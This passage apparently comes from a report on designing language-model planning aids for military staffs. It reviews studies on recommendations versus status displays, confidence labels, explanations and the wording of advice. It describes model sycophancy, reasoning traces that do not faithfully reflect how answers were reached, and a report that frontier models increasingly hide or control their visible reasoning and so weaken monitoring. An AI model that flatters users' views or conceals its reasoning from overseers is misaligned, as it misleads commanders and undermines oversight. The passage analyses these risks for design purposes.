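| Status report | Twelve enemy vehicles are 40 minutes from the river. The bridge is intact. The ford is impassable to vehicles (engineers, Monday). The reserve is 25 minutes from either crossing. | Notice that Monday's report is old and look for a newer one |
| Unranked options | The reserve can block the bridge, wait at the crossroads behind it, or help to demolish it. | Notice that no option covers the ford, and ask why |
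| Ranked options | 1. Block the bridge. 2. Wait at the crossroads. 3. Demolish the bridge. | Look beyond the order of the list and notice that the ford is missing |
| Single recommendation | Recommend that the reserve block the bridge. | Think of the alternatives, then compare them with the recommendation |
| Instruction | Reserve: move to the bridge now. | Think of the alternatives and object before the company has gone too far to turn back |

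The status report gives the false statement and its date, so a reader who knows that the river has been falling can challenge it directly. The list of options omits the statement, and the only sign of it is a missing option. Ranking the options adds a distraction, because the natural way to question a ranked list is to ask whether the second item should be first, and reordering these three items would not add the ford. The instruction requires the same thinking as the recommendation, but if the company drives off before the officer has finished thinking, the officer has in effect agreed.

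A status report can still be unsafe. A real one might have sixty lines instead of four, and a tired officer could easily miss the word "Monday". Even this version contains interpretation, because somebody concluded "impassable" from a measurement. An officer who believes it will send the reserve to the bridge just as surely as one who obeys the instruction.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* makes a similar distinction between American systems. TITAN ground stations gather and display battlefield data, while Thunderforge and Maven also suggest courses of action, which, according to the paper, "reshapes the decision space".

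### Status displays and command displays

Psychologists compared these forms long before language models existed, using aids that showed fixed types of message. A status display shows users what is happening, and a command display shows them what to do. Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people in a simulated aircraft-identification task status information, a recommendation, or both. When the aid was wrong, performance fell more for people who saw a recommendation than for those who saw only status information.

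Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, ran the comparison with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had a status display, which showed where ice had formed, nine had a command display, which showed the appropriate response, and nine had no aid. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the same trial in more detail. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight, on the tailplane (the small wing at the back) in another eight, and nowhere in the remaining four. The location matters because the remedies are roughly opposite. A pilot lowers the nose when an iced wing stalls, but raises it when an iced tailplane does. The displayed information was right 70% of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes, so pilots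 had physical evidence to compare with the display.

Both displays helped the pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but left them worse off than pilots with no aid when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information was especially harmful with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues report that the aircraft stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, but they do not give separate figures for the two displays.

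These rates allow a rough estimate of how reliable such an aid has to be before it is worth having. If it is right with probability *r*, the overall stall rate in per cent is

18.08*r* + 88.89(1 − *r*)

At the trial's reliability of 0.70, this comes to 39%, compared with 30% for unaided pilots, so the pilots would have stalled less often without the aid. The aid breaks even only when *r* reaches about 0.83. The estimate is uncertain, because 88.89% is eight ninths and may come from very few approaches. But it shows how an aid that is usually right can do harm overall when its errors hurt much more than its correct advice helps.

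Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy in a simulated targeting task. The aid either organised the relevant information or recommended pairings, and it was right 60% or 80% of the time. Reliable advice shortened decision times compared with working unaided. With the 80% aid, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, while with the 60% aid, both reduced accuracy.

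A common summary of this research is that recommendations save time when they are right and do more harm than status information when they are wrong. All three experiments support the second claim, although wrong status information also did harm, and in the targeting task recommendations did more harm only with the more reliable aid. An army that improves a planning aid from 60% to 80% reliability could therefore find its remaining errors harder to catch.

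The evidence that correct recommendations save time is weaker than the summary implies. The saving in the targeting task was relative to no aid, and accurate status information also helped in the icing trial, so neither finding establishes that a correct recommendation is faster than correct status information. It plausibly is, because a command spares the crew the step from diagnosis to action, as Bragg and colleagues point out. But the crew can also notice a problem during that step. A pilot who reads "tailplane" has to recall what to do about tailplane ice, and may realise while doing so that the controls don't feel like tailplane ice.

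The two accounts of the icing trial give different advice. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues would allow command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, but prefer status displays when a wrong action would be very serious or the crew has more time. For a staff planning the next day's operation, a status display is the better choice under both rules.

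### Options that the list leaves out

A list of options seems to be a compromise, since it saves the staff some work but leaves the choice to them. St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, tested how much choice such a list leaves, with 16 US Navy officers trained in air warfare. Eight had served as commanding officers or tactical action officers, who direct a warship's response to threats. The officers looked at printed screens showing eight aircraft near their ship in the Persian Gulf, for up to 15 seconds each. Five aircraft appeared to be commercial and three appeared to be hostile, and all behaved somewhat provocatively. The officers gave whatever orders they thought right and rated each aircraft's threat from 1 to 7.

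Each screen included a list of possible responses, and every officer saw all eight aircraft with three versions of the list. The full list ran from routine monitoring to preparing weapons. The short list contained only the responses that suited the apparent type of aircraft, such as five mild ones for commercial aircraft. The highlighted list showed every response and marked the suitable ones in colour. Under the instructions, the listed responses were only suggestions, and officers could order something else or do nothing.

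Officers gave milder orders towards apparently commercial aircraft with the short list than with the full or highlighted list, but their threat ratings did not change. The highlighted list produced much the same orders as the full list, so marking some responses as suitable had far less influence than removing the rest. St. John concludes that the list works like a memory aid, directing attention to the responses it contains without changing how officers interpret the situation. Many officers ran down the list, sometimes with a finger, deciding on each item in turn.

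In the river example, an officer could rate the ford as a serious danger and still send the reserve to the bridge, because no option on the list deals with the ford. Asking officers whether they understand the situation would not reveal the problem.

The experiment had no correct answers, so milder orders were not necessarily worse, and they may well have been better when the aircraft was probably an airliner. St. John also concludes that experience gave no protection, but the statistic reported for this shows only that the more and less experienced officers gave equally aggressive orders on average. It does not show whether the short list shifted both groups equally, and a comparison with eight officers in each group could hardly settle that. One serving tactical action officer from a modern destroyer did show a strong effect, so experience does not guarantee protection.

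Of ten officers asked which version they would want on watch, seven chose the highlighted list, three chose the full one and none chose the short one. A language model planner can't easily provide either of the versions they preferred. Experts could compile the Navy's full list from ships' standing battle orders, but nobody can list every way to defend a river, so three courses of action from a language model are always a short list. The planner could partly make up for this by listing the options it rejected and the assumption that ruled out each one, such as "ford: too deep on Monday".

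### Assertive, tentative and questioning advice

Experiments on language models have so far focused more on the wording of a single piece of advice than on lists of options. None of the recent experiments described here varied the order of options, preselected one as a default, or used military participants. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) has the closest military connection, since its lead author works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but its 320 participants came from an online recruitment platform.

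These participants used a few personal details to judge whether somebody earned above a certain income, or whether a pupil passed a course. They saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The predictions were right about 70% of the time. After each of 20 cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

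Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation. More forceful language did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to taper off with the most extreme wording, which also made responses much slower. These results give little support to the idea that people follow an assertive model more than a plain one.

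The extra reliance did not measurably improve accuracy. The aid was right 70% of the time, so each additional percentage point of reliance on its correct predictions would add 0.7 points of accuracy, and each additional point on its wrong ones would remove 0.3. If reliance had risen equally for both, accuracy should have gone up. Either the gain was too small to detect or, as Marusich and colleagues suggest from an exploratory analysis, the extra reliance came largely from cases in which the prediction was wrong.

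Advice can mislead people even when it comes with no reasoning. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions and some without. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more errors than people who saw none. When the AI gave only a label, with no reasoning, tutors were wrong on 66% of those questions and online participants on 76%, so expertise helped only modestly. The label did not cause all of these errors, since some people would have been wrong without it.

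People can also find a model's advice convincing without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. The chatbots stated opinions and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers did, and participants found them more trustworthy and convincing. Donations did not differ between the groups. This is a reason not to infer influence from ratings of trust, but it is less informative about staff work, because most people already have a view on how much they want to give, while an officer may have no view on a river crossing until the model supplies one.

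By contrast, people may rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", according to earlier research reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026). Whether this helps depends on calibration, meaning whether the model expresses more doubt when its answers are more likely to be wrong.

A more ambitious design replaces the suggestion with a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 participants judge whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some got a causal explanation from an AI system, others got the same kind of information as a question, and others got no feedback. Participants who got questions identified flawed statements better than the other two groups.

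This is encouraging, but the system behind the explanations was always correct. The question "Is the ford still too deep?" would present the river problem well, but only a system that had already identified the doubtful assumption could ask it. The model in the example would more likely ask "Which unit should block the bridge?", which is a recommendation to block the bridge, phrased as a question. Danry and colleagues' result therefore supports using questions to convey a correct analysis, but it does not show what happens when the analysis is wrong.

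Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, added questions to a copy of a decision aid for treating back pain and interviewed six expert clinicians who knew the original. One question was when and where on the spine the patient had had surgery. The clinicians generally thought the questions would not help them reflect much, because they already considered most of the factors or thought them unimportant. They saw some value in the questions as reminders at the end of a long day and as a way to show novices how the aid worked.

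Six interviews cannot show whether questions prevent errors, but the clinicians' objections would also apply in a military headquarters. Obvious questions, such as whether the staff has considered the terrain, will soon annoy a major. Questions can also contain false premises, just as recommendations can. When Fischer and colleagues used a language model to write questions automatically, a few referred to measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data.

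The clinicians' aid still displayed its predictions next to the questions. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of decision aids for pilots, attributes inappropriate reliance to designs centred on a recommendation. Fischer and colleagues likewise favour "forward-looking" support, which helps people develop their own reasoning, compare options and consider consequences before settling on an answer. In the river example, such an aid might show how the choice of crossing changes with the depth of the ford.

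### Asking for advice can change the analysis

The five versions of the river report all contained the same mistake, and most experiments on framing also hold the content constant. But in practice, a language model may give a different analysis to a staff officer who asks for a recommendation than to one who asks for an assessment.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) measured how often four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withheld a causal conclusion and explained why. Each model received six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI, in which two things occurred together but the evidence could not establish that one caused the other. Some prompts asked the models to examine the evidence as an academic would, and others asked for practical advice. The models withheld a conclusion and explained why in 92% to 100% of the academic trials but in only 7%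 to 18% of the practical ones. When a practical prompt asked for concrete recommendations or a supporting rationale, only one response in 200 did so.

A military equivalent would be a report that attacks on a road fell after patrols increased. A model asked what the data show might point out that the attackers could have moved elsewhere. If the question were how many patrols to send next month, the same model might assume that the patrols caused the drop and supply a number. An officer who received only the number would have no sign that the model could have warned about the other explanation.

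Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical answers "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the answers became cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently recognise the problem. But the follow-up prompt directed them to it, and staff who haven't noticed the weakness won't think to use such a prompt. A safer routine would be to request the assessment first, keep it on file and attach it to any recommendation that follows. Okumura suggests a related arrangement, in which one AI agent writes the proposal and another checks its causal claims.

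### When seconds matter

The best case for directive wording comes from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report identity and altitude. When another aircraft gets too close, the system announces "Traffic, traffic", which is a status message. If the danger grows, it issues an instruction such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would pass closest to each other. Pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within about five seconds, which is too little time to compare a ranked list of options.

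The instruction also coordinates two crews who cannot consult each other. If both aircraft carry the system, it instructs one to climb and the other to descend, and each instruction is safe only if the other crew does not move in the same direction. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The other crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

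Several conditions make such obedience reasonable. The system has one narrow task, for which it uses a few measurements and a small set of vertical manoeuvres. Engineers tested the logic on huge numbers of simulated encounters, and airlines around the world use standardised versions of it. Pilots rehearse the response in simulators until it is immediate. An unnecessary instruction usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet off its altitude, which the crew can correct a minute later.

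A language model planner meets none of these conditions at present. Its task is as broad as the commander's problem. Testers can measure how often it extracts a date or a grid reference correctly, but they have no single correct answer against which to score a plan. Richard and colleagues also warn that the model's options may differ from one staff to the next. Soldiers can drill their response to a fixed command, but not to a plan that nobody has seen before. An army can train them to check plans, but that is the opposite of immediate compliance. It may also be too late to correct an error once soldiers have acted on it, for example if a reserve company has already driven to the wrong crossing.

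Planners also rarely have to decide within seconds. In the river example, the enemy is 40 minutes away and the reserve needs 25 minutes to move, which leaves the staff 15 minutes to read four lines and ask about the ford. When soldiers do have only seconds, such as when a radar detects incoming rockets, a direct instruction like "take cover" is appropriate. But a simple alarm can give that instruction and is much easier to test than a language model.

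## Showing confidence and reasons alongside the advice

Nobody can test a language model planner as thoroughly as a rocket alarm, so some of its advice will be wrong, and the staff have to work out which. Designers can help by adding a statement of confidence, reasons, or both. Ideally, these additions make people more selective about which advice they follow, but they can also make people follow more advice, or less, regardless of whether it is right.

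### Four meanings of "90%"

Suppose the planner in the river example writes "The ford is impassable to vehicles (90%)". An officer could read the number in four ways.

| Meaning | Where the number comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | Testers compared the planner's answers with known ones, and 90% were right | Whether this ford resembles the cases in the test |
| Probability of this answer | Of all the statements that get this number, 90% prove true | How much harm the other 10% would do |
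| Verbal self-report | The model generated the characters "90%" in the same way as the rest of the sentence | Whether the number has any relation to how often such statements are true |
| Confidence in sources | An analyst judged the underlying reports to be recent, first-hand and consistent | How likely the event is |

The officer wants to know how far to trust a particular sentence, which requires a measure of confidence in that sentence. It is easy to substitute confidence in the system as a whole, as the West Point cadets did when they gave more weight to individual identifications from an "extensively tested" algorithm.

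Confidence in an estimate is different from the estimated likelihood of an event. An analyst with excellent sources may be highly confident that an attack is as likely as not, while a colleague with one poor source may think an attack very likely but have little confidence in that estimate. A language model can write "high confidence" in the style of an intelligence report even if no one has assessed a source.

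### From tested accuracy to a single contact

The probability that a flagged contact is hostile depends on how common hostile contacts are as well as on the classifier's accuracy, and it can be much lower than the accuracy figure. Suppose 5% of the contacts on a surveillance screen are hostile, and a classifier flags 90% of the hostile contacts (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). Out of 1,000 contacts, 50 are hostile, and the classifier flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 140 flagged contacts, 45 are hostile, or about 32%.

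In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the probability that a flagged contact is hostile is

*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

An officer who reads "90% accurate" as "90% likely to be hostile" overstates the danger almost threefold. An accuracy of 90% is also unimpressive here, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be right for 95% of these contacts. Only 5 of the 860 unflagged contacts (0.6%) are hostile, so using one accuracy figure for both outputs makes a flag seem more reliable than it is and the absence of a flag seem less reliable.

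The probability that a flagged contact is hostile also depends on the share of all contacts that are hostile, so it can change even when the software does not. If 30% of contacts are hostile, a flagged one is hostile 79% of the time, and if half are hostile, the figure is 90%. A staff that learned to trust the flags during an enemy offensive would be wrong to trust them as much a month later, when most of the traffic is civilian. Psychologists have found that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alarm and less willing to relax when there is none, whereas missed threats mainly have the second effect.

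### When the label itself is wrong

Even a number meant as the probability of this answer can be badly calibrated. Suppose a planner labels 100 recommendations "90%" and 70 of them prove right. How much the gap of 20 percentage points matters depends on the stakes. If acting on a right recommendation gains one unit and acting on a wrong one costs four, then acting on a recommendation that is right with probability *p* is worth, on average,

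*p* − 4(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is above 80%. The officer expects to gain half a unit per recommendation based on the labelled 90%, but at the true 70% loses half a unit on average, or 50 units over the hundred recommendations. The label therefore makes advice that the officer should decline look well worth taking.

Changing every label to "70%" would correct the calibration, but the officer would then decline all 100 recommendations, which avoids the loss but makes the planner useless. The planner would be much more useful if it could accurately label half of them "95%" and the other half "45%". The average would still be 70%, but the officer could act on the first 50 for a gain of 37.5 units and decline the rest. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. People need it to choose which recommendations to follow,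 and even a perfectly calibrated display can lack it.

### Experiments that displayed reliability

In the icing trial by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots did worse with inaccurate information than with no aid. McGuirl and Sarter later tested a possible remedy in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an aid based on a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

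The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is the best evidence that they relied on the aid selectively, because pilots who had merely come to trust it more would have persisted with its advice. But the circumstances were favourable, because a pilot who picks the wrong remedy for ice can tell from the aircraft's behaviour within moments, and the display then gives a reason to trust that behaviour over the aid's advice. A military staff that has adopted the wrong plan may get no such signal until the next day.

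Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) and Neyedli and colleagues (2011) studied an aid for soldiers who must decide whether to shoot. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes the device and the experiments. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target is "unknown" and may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The base-rate problem therefore arises again, because the meaning of "unknown" depends on how many of the people who don't reply are hostile.

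To measure reliance, the researchers used signal detection theory, which starts from how often a person shoots enemies and how often the same person shoots friends. Those two rates yield two further measures. Sensitivity is how well the person tells enemies from friends, and response bias is how readily the person shoots at all. The theory also gives the best possible bias. If correct decisions cost nothing, the soldier should shoot when what is visible is at least β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, where

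β = [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy]

If 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies and both errors are equally bad, β is 0.25, and the soldier should shoot even when the target looks somewhat more like a friend. If shooting a friend is four times as bad, β rises to 1 and the soldier should go by appearance alone. Comparing a participant's actual bias with the optimal bias shows whether they relied on the aid too much or too little.

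Participants in the first experiment had difficulty estimating how reliable the aid was. Bryant reports that when the researchers told them its true reliability, they trusted it and relied on it appropriately. Their overall reliance moved closer to the right level, but this does not mean that they got better at picking out the friends among the "unknown" targets.

The third experiment compared ways of drawing the reliability information, including a symbol that faded as reliability fell. The fading symbol increased sensitivity, meaning participants were better at telling enemies from friends. Combining reliability and identity in one symbol also led to more appropriate reliance than showing them separately. Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so the results are more useful for designing a display than for estimating how many lives it would save.

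The project also showed why asking people whether they trust an aid is a poor test of a display. In the first experiment, participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability correlated with their trust, and their trust correlated with their reliance, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. In the second, changing how the aid switched on and presented its feedback altered trust but generally not reliance. In 2026, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) similarly concluded that aviators' self-reported trust was not enough to predict their use of automation, whereas a higher workload made them comply more.

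Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, found that an uncertainty display can also remove useful caution. They tested 36 active-duty US soldiers and included 29 of them in the analysis. In a virtual-reality street, the soldiers decided from a figure's camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. Every figure had a box around it, and two of the three conditions added an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, drawn as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate updated ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure walked closer.

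Neither display clearly changed the overall error rate, but both changed the kind of error soldiers made about distant figures in unmixed camouflage. With only the box, soldiers were wrong 18% of the time when they answered "enemy" and 38% of the time when they answered "friendly", which suggests that they needed more evidence before calling somebody an enemy. With the dots, the figures were 33% and 37%, and with the bar both were 39%. The estimates are imprecise, and one of the bar's figures lies outside its own printed interval, probably because of a misprint, but both displays narrowed the gap between the two error rates.

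Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the target was hard to see. But the soldiers took only 3.3 seconds on average to answer. By then, a figure that started 75 metres away had walked a few metres, and the estimate had barely begun to improve. The soldiers apparently relied on the display most when its estimate was least accurate, even though the display was meant to show how uncertain the estimate was.

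The instructor pilots and the soldiers may have differed because the pilots had time to check the display against what the aircraft did next. A confidence score that changes from case to case can make people more selective about which advice they follow if they have other evidence and time to compare it with the score. If they lack either, they are likely to rely on the score alone.

### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

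A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers can use those probabilities to estimate the model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the highest. For trivia questions with short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

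A staff officer at a keyboard can usually only ask the model how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found this less accurate than reading the model's probabilities. Other work found that models are often overconfident when asked to put their confidence into words, particularly about specialised knowledge.

In the first experiment, people recruited online saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers then compared how well the readers and the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while their readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities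 contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were, but the study's design exaggerates this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A person used to ordinary questions had good reason to expect better. Readers' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because it is measured by comparing answers within the same set.

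In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, whatever their real confidence, and varied the length of the explanation. Readers responded strongly to the wording. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, and least confident in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong. An officer who asks a planner for a fuller justification may therefore become more confident in its advice without learning anything about whether the advice is right.

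Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved because the hedges were accurate. But this was a selection from existing data, so nobody has yet used such an assistant long enough to learn that its hedges are worth heeding.

Better discrimination did not lead to more accurate answers. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to replace it with. A military staff can often find one, since an officer who doubts a statement about a ford can look for another report, ask the engineers or send a patrol. An honest hedge from the model may therefore be more useful to a staff than it was to the participants.

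These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model's probabilities match its accuracy. The finding about readers' difficulty is probably less outdated, because that difficulty comes from prose that is equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong.

These methods are harder to apply to planning. A planner could attach a probability to a factual claim such as the depth of the ford, and the staff could later check how often such claims were true. For a whole course of action, there is no list of possible answers and usually no way to judge it afterwards, because nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out. CSET adds that some uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do cannot be removed. A statement such as "This plan has an 80% chance of success" is therefore almost always a verbal self-report,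 however precise it looks.

### When reasons help and when they only persuade

Suppose the planner supports its claim about the ford with the sentence "Deep water and soft banks make it impassable to vehicles." That would sound just as plausible if the river had fallen. "Engineers measured 1.6 metres on Monday" gives the officer something to check, which is much quicker than redoing the analysis. A reason helps people catch errors when it contains a claim that they can check and that would probably look different if the answer were wrong. Otherwise it can only make the answer more or less appealing. Source data of the kind that led Israeli personnel to treat officers and software alike can pass this test, but a well-written paragraph often can't.

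In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) examined what happens when readers can follow an explanation but can't check the answer. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered half of the problems correctly. About 25 people in each of five conditions judged whether the model's answers were right and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.

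One group saw only the answer. A second saw an explanation supporting the answer, and a third saw arguments for and against it. A fourth saw the reasoning trace (the text a reasoning model generates before it answers), and a fifth saw a summary of the trace.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
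| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell them apart. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but the full trace left it unchanged while raising acceptance of right answers by almost 15. People judged correctly 60.4% of the time with either the trace or the two-sided explanation, compared with 53.8% with the answer alone. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two conditions is around seven points. No group's acceptance of wrong answers differed from the answer-only group's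 by clearly more than chance.

The one-sided argument seems to have mostly persuaded, since its readers accepted the most wrong answers, and arguments on both sides seem the most promising of the five. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a strike, the two-sided version is better than the trace despite their equal accuracy. But even readers of the two-sided version accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

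People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other explanation. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. An army that chooses a system by asking officers which explanations they like could easily buy the most persuasive one rather than the one that best helps them judge its answers.

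In one experiment that Palod and colleagues review, explanations made people rely more on answers to general-knowledge questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies within the explanation, both of which give the reader something to check.

This also explains why asking for reasons helped in the staff college wargame. The reply was useful as long as it included an assumption that the staff could vary and test, even if it did not accurately describe how the model reached its figure.

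### Advice that agrees with the officer

A language model can also persuade users by agreeing with them, without informing them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that please or agree with the user instead of correct ones. Palod and colleagues cite research suggesting that training models to give warm, satisfying responses can make them more sycophantic and less accurate. They suspect, but have not tested, that the same training is why one-sided explanations are so convincing.

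The damage is easiest to see as a loss of information. Suppose a commander thinks a plan is 60% likely to work, says so to a planner, and asks for its assessment. If the planner endorses 80% of the plans that would work and 20% of those that would not, its endorsement should raise the commander's estimate to

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

Now suppose that knowing the commander's preference makes the planner endorse 95% of the good plans and 85% of the bad ones. Its endorsement should then raise the estimate only to 0.63. The commander cannot tell which planner wrote the endorsement, because the wording is the same in both cases. A commander who mistakes the second endorsement for the first will go ahead with far too much confidence and feel that an independent adviser has confirmed the plan.

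An objection from the second planner would be strong evidence that a plan is bad, since it objects to only 5% of good plans, but it would rarely object. This kind of calculation shows only how much harm sycophancy could do. Tests are needed to find out how often military planners' output favours the commander's view. Each test would submit the same plan twice, once as the commander's favourite and once as the option the commander wants to reject. Any difference between the two verdicts would be a direct measure of sycophancy.

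Staffs can reduce the risk by asking for an assessment before anyone types a preference, and by describing all the plans in similar detail. In the staff college wargame, extra detail alone seemed to influence the verdicts. A commander's early analysis of the mission still protects against accepting odd recommendations, but only if it stays out of the request.

### Answers without visible reasoning

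Reasoning traces are not a full record of how a model reaches its answer, though they seemed to offer a way around persuasive explanations because the model generates them before it answers, rather than afterwards to justify the result. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which traces did not faithfully reflect that process, and they point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something closer to a summary than the trace itself.

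The reasoning trace may also be getting less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

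When a step is missing from a model's reasoning trace, a staff officer cannot infer that the model skipped it. A planning model could rule out the southern ford, recommend the bridge and show a trace that mentions only the bridge. If the officer then asks why it left out the ford, the model will generate a new explanation, which may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

Inaccurate explanations from the model are still a problem after the operation, when incidents are investigated. The institute's earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, for which it interviewed 25 experts, counts such investigations as part of oversight. If a company drove to the wrong crossing, investigators would learn more about why from a record of which reports the planning model had opened than from the model's explanation. Ordinary software can keep that record without the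 model's help, and the record remains accurate even if the explanation is not.

### What a useful display would contain

For the ford, a display built on this evidence might look like this:

> The ford is impassable to vehicles, based on the depth of 1.6 m that engineers measured at 09:00 on Monday. The river gauge has fallen 40 cm since then, which is evidence against this. I have not opened the 14 patrol reports from Tuesday to Thursday. Of 50 earlier statements based on measurements this old, 31 were still true. If this one is wrong, the southern route is open and the reserve is at the bridge.

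The first line gives a reason that somebody can check, and the second gives the best argument against it. The third comes from the software's log, so it does not depend on the model detecting what it left out. That line would have led the staff to the patrol that saw enemy scouts at the ford.

The record replaces a bare percentage with a count of similar cases. "31 of 50" shows that the number comes from experience, and how much. Many researchers expect people to understand frequencies better than percentages, although Gardony and colleagues' row of dots did no better than their bar. If there is no record, the line should be blank. A number invented by the model would be worse than none, because officers would treat it as a measurement. For an alert about a contact, the equivalent line would be "45 of the last 140 flags in this area were hostile", which includes the base rate and spares the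 officer the arithmetic.

The last line describes the consequences of an error instead of giving the recommendation an overall score, because an officer who knows that a mistake would leave a crossing open can decide how carefully to check the statement.

All five lines should be visible at once. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing the probability that a target on a tactical map had been correctly identified. Users understood the situation better when a permanent label showed the number than when they had to move the pointer over a dot to see it. The study had few users, but the result is plausible because a tired officer is unlikely to hover over sixty symbols. But permanent text takes up room, and five lines for every statement in a long summary would make the important statements hard to find. A planner could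 reserve all five lines for the few facts that would change the recommendation if they were false.

No experiment has tested this combination with military staffs and a language model. An army could run one during an ordinary exercise by planting an outdated report among the current ones and counting how many staffs find it with each version of the display. It should also plant some sound but surprising reports and count how many the staffs wrongly reject.

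## Which parts of a decision the model is given

A clear display helps an officer judge a statement, but the harm a wrong statement does depends on which planning step the model performed and who acts on its output next. Role scoping means setting which parts of a decision process a model may perform, and when.

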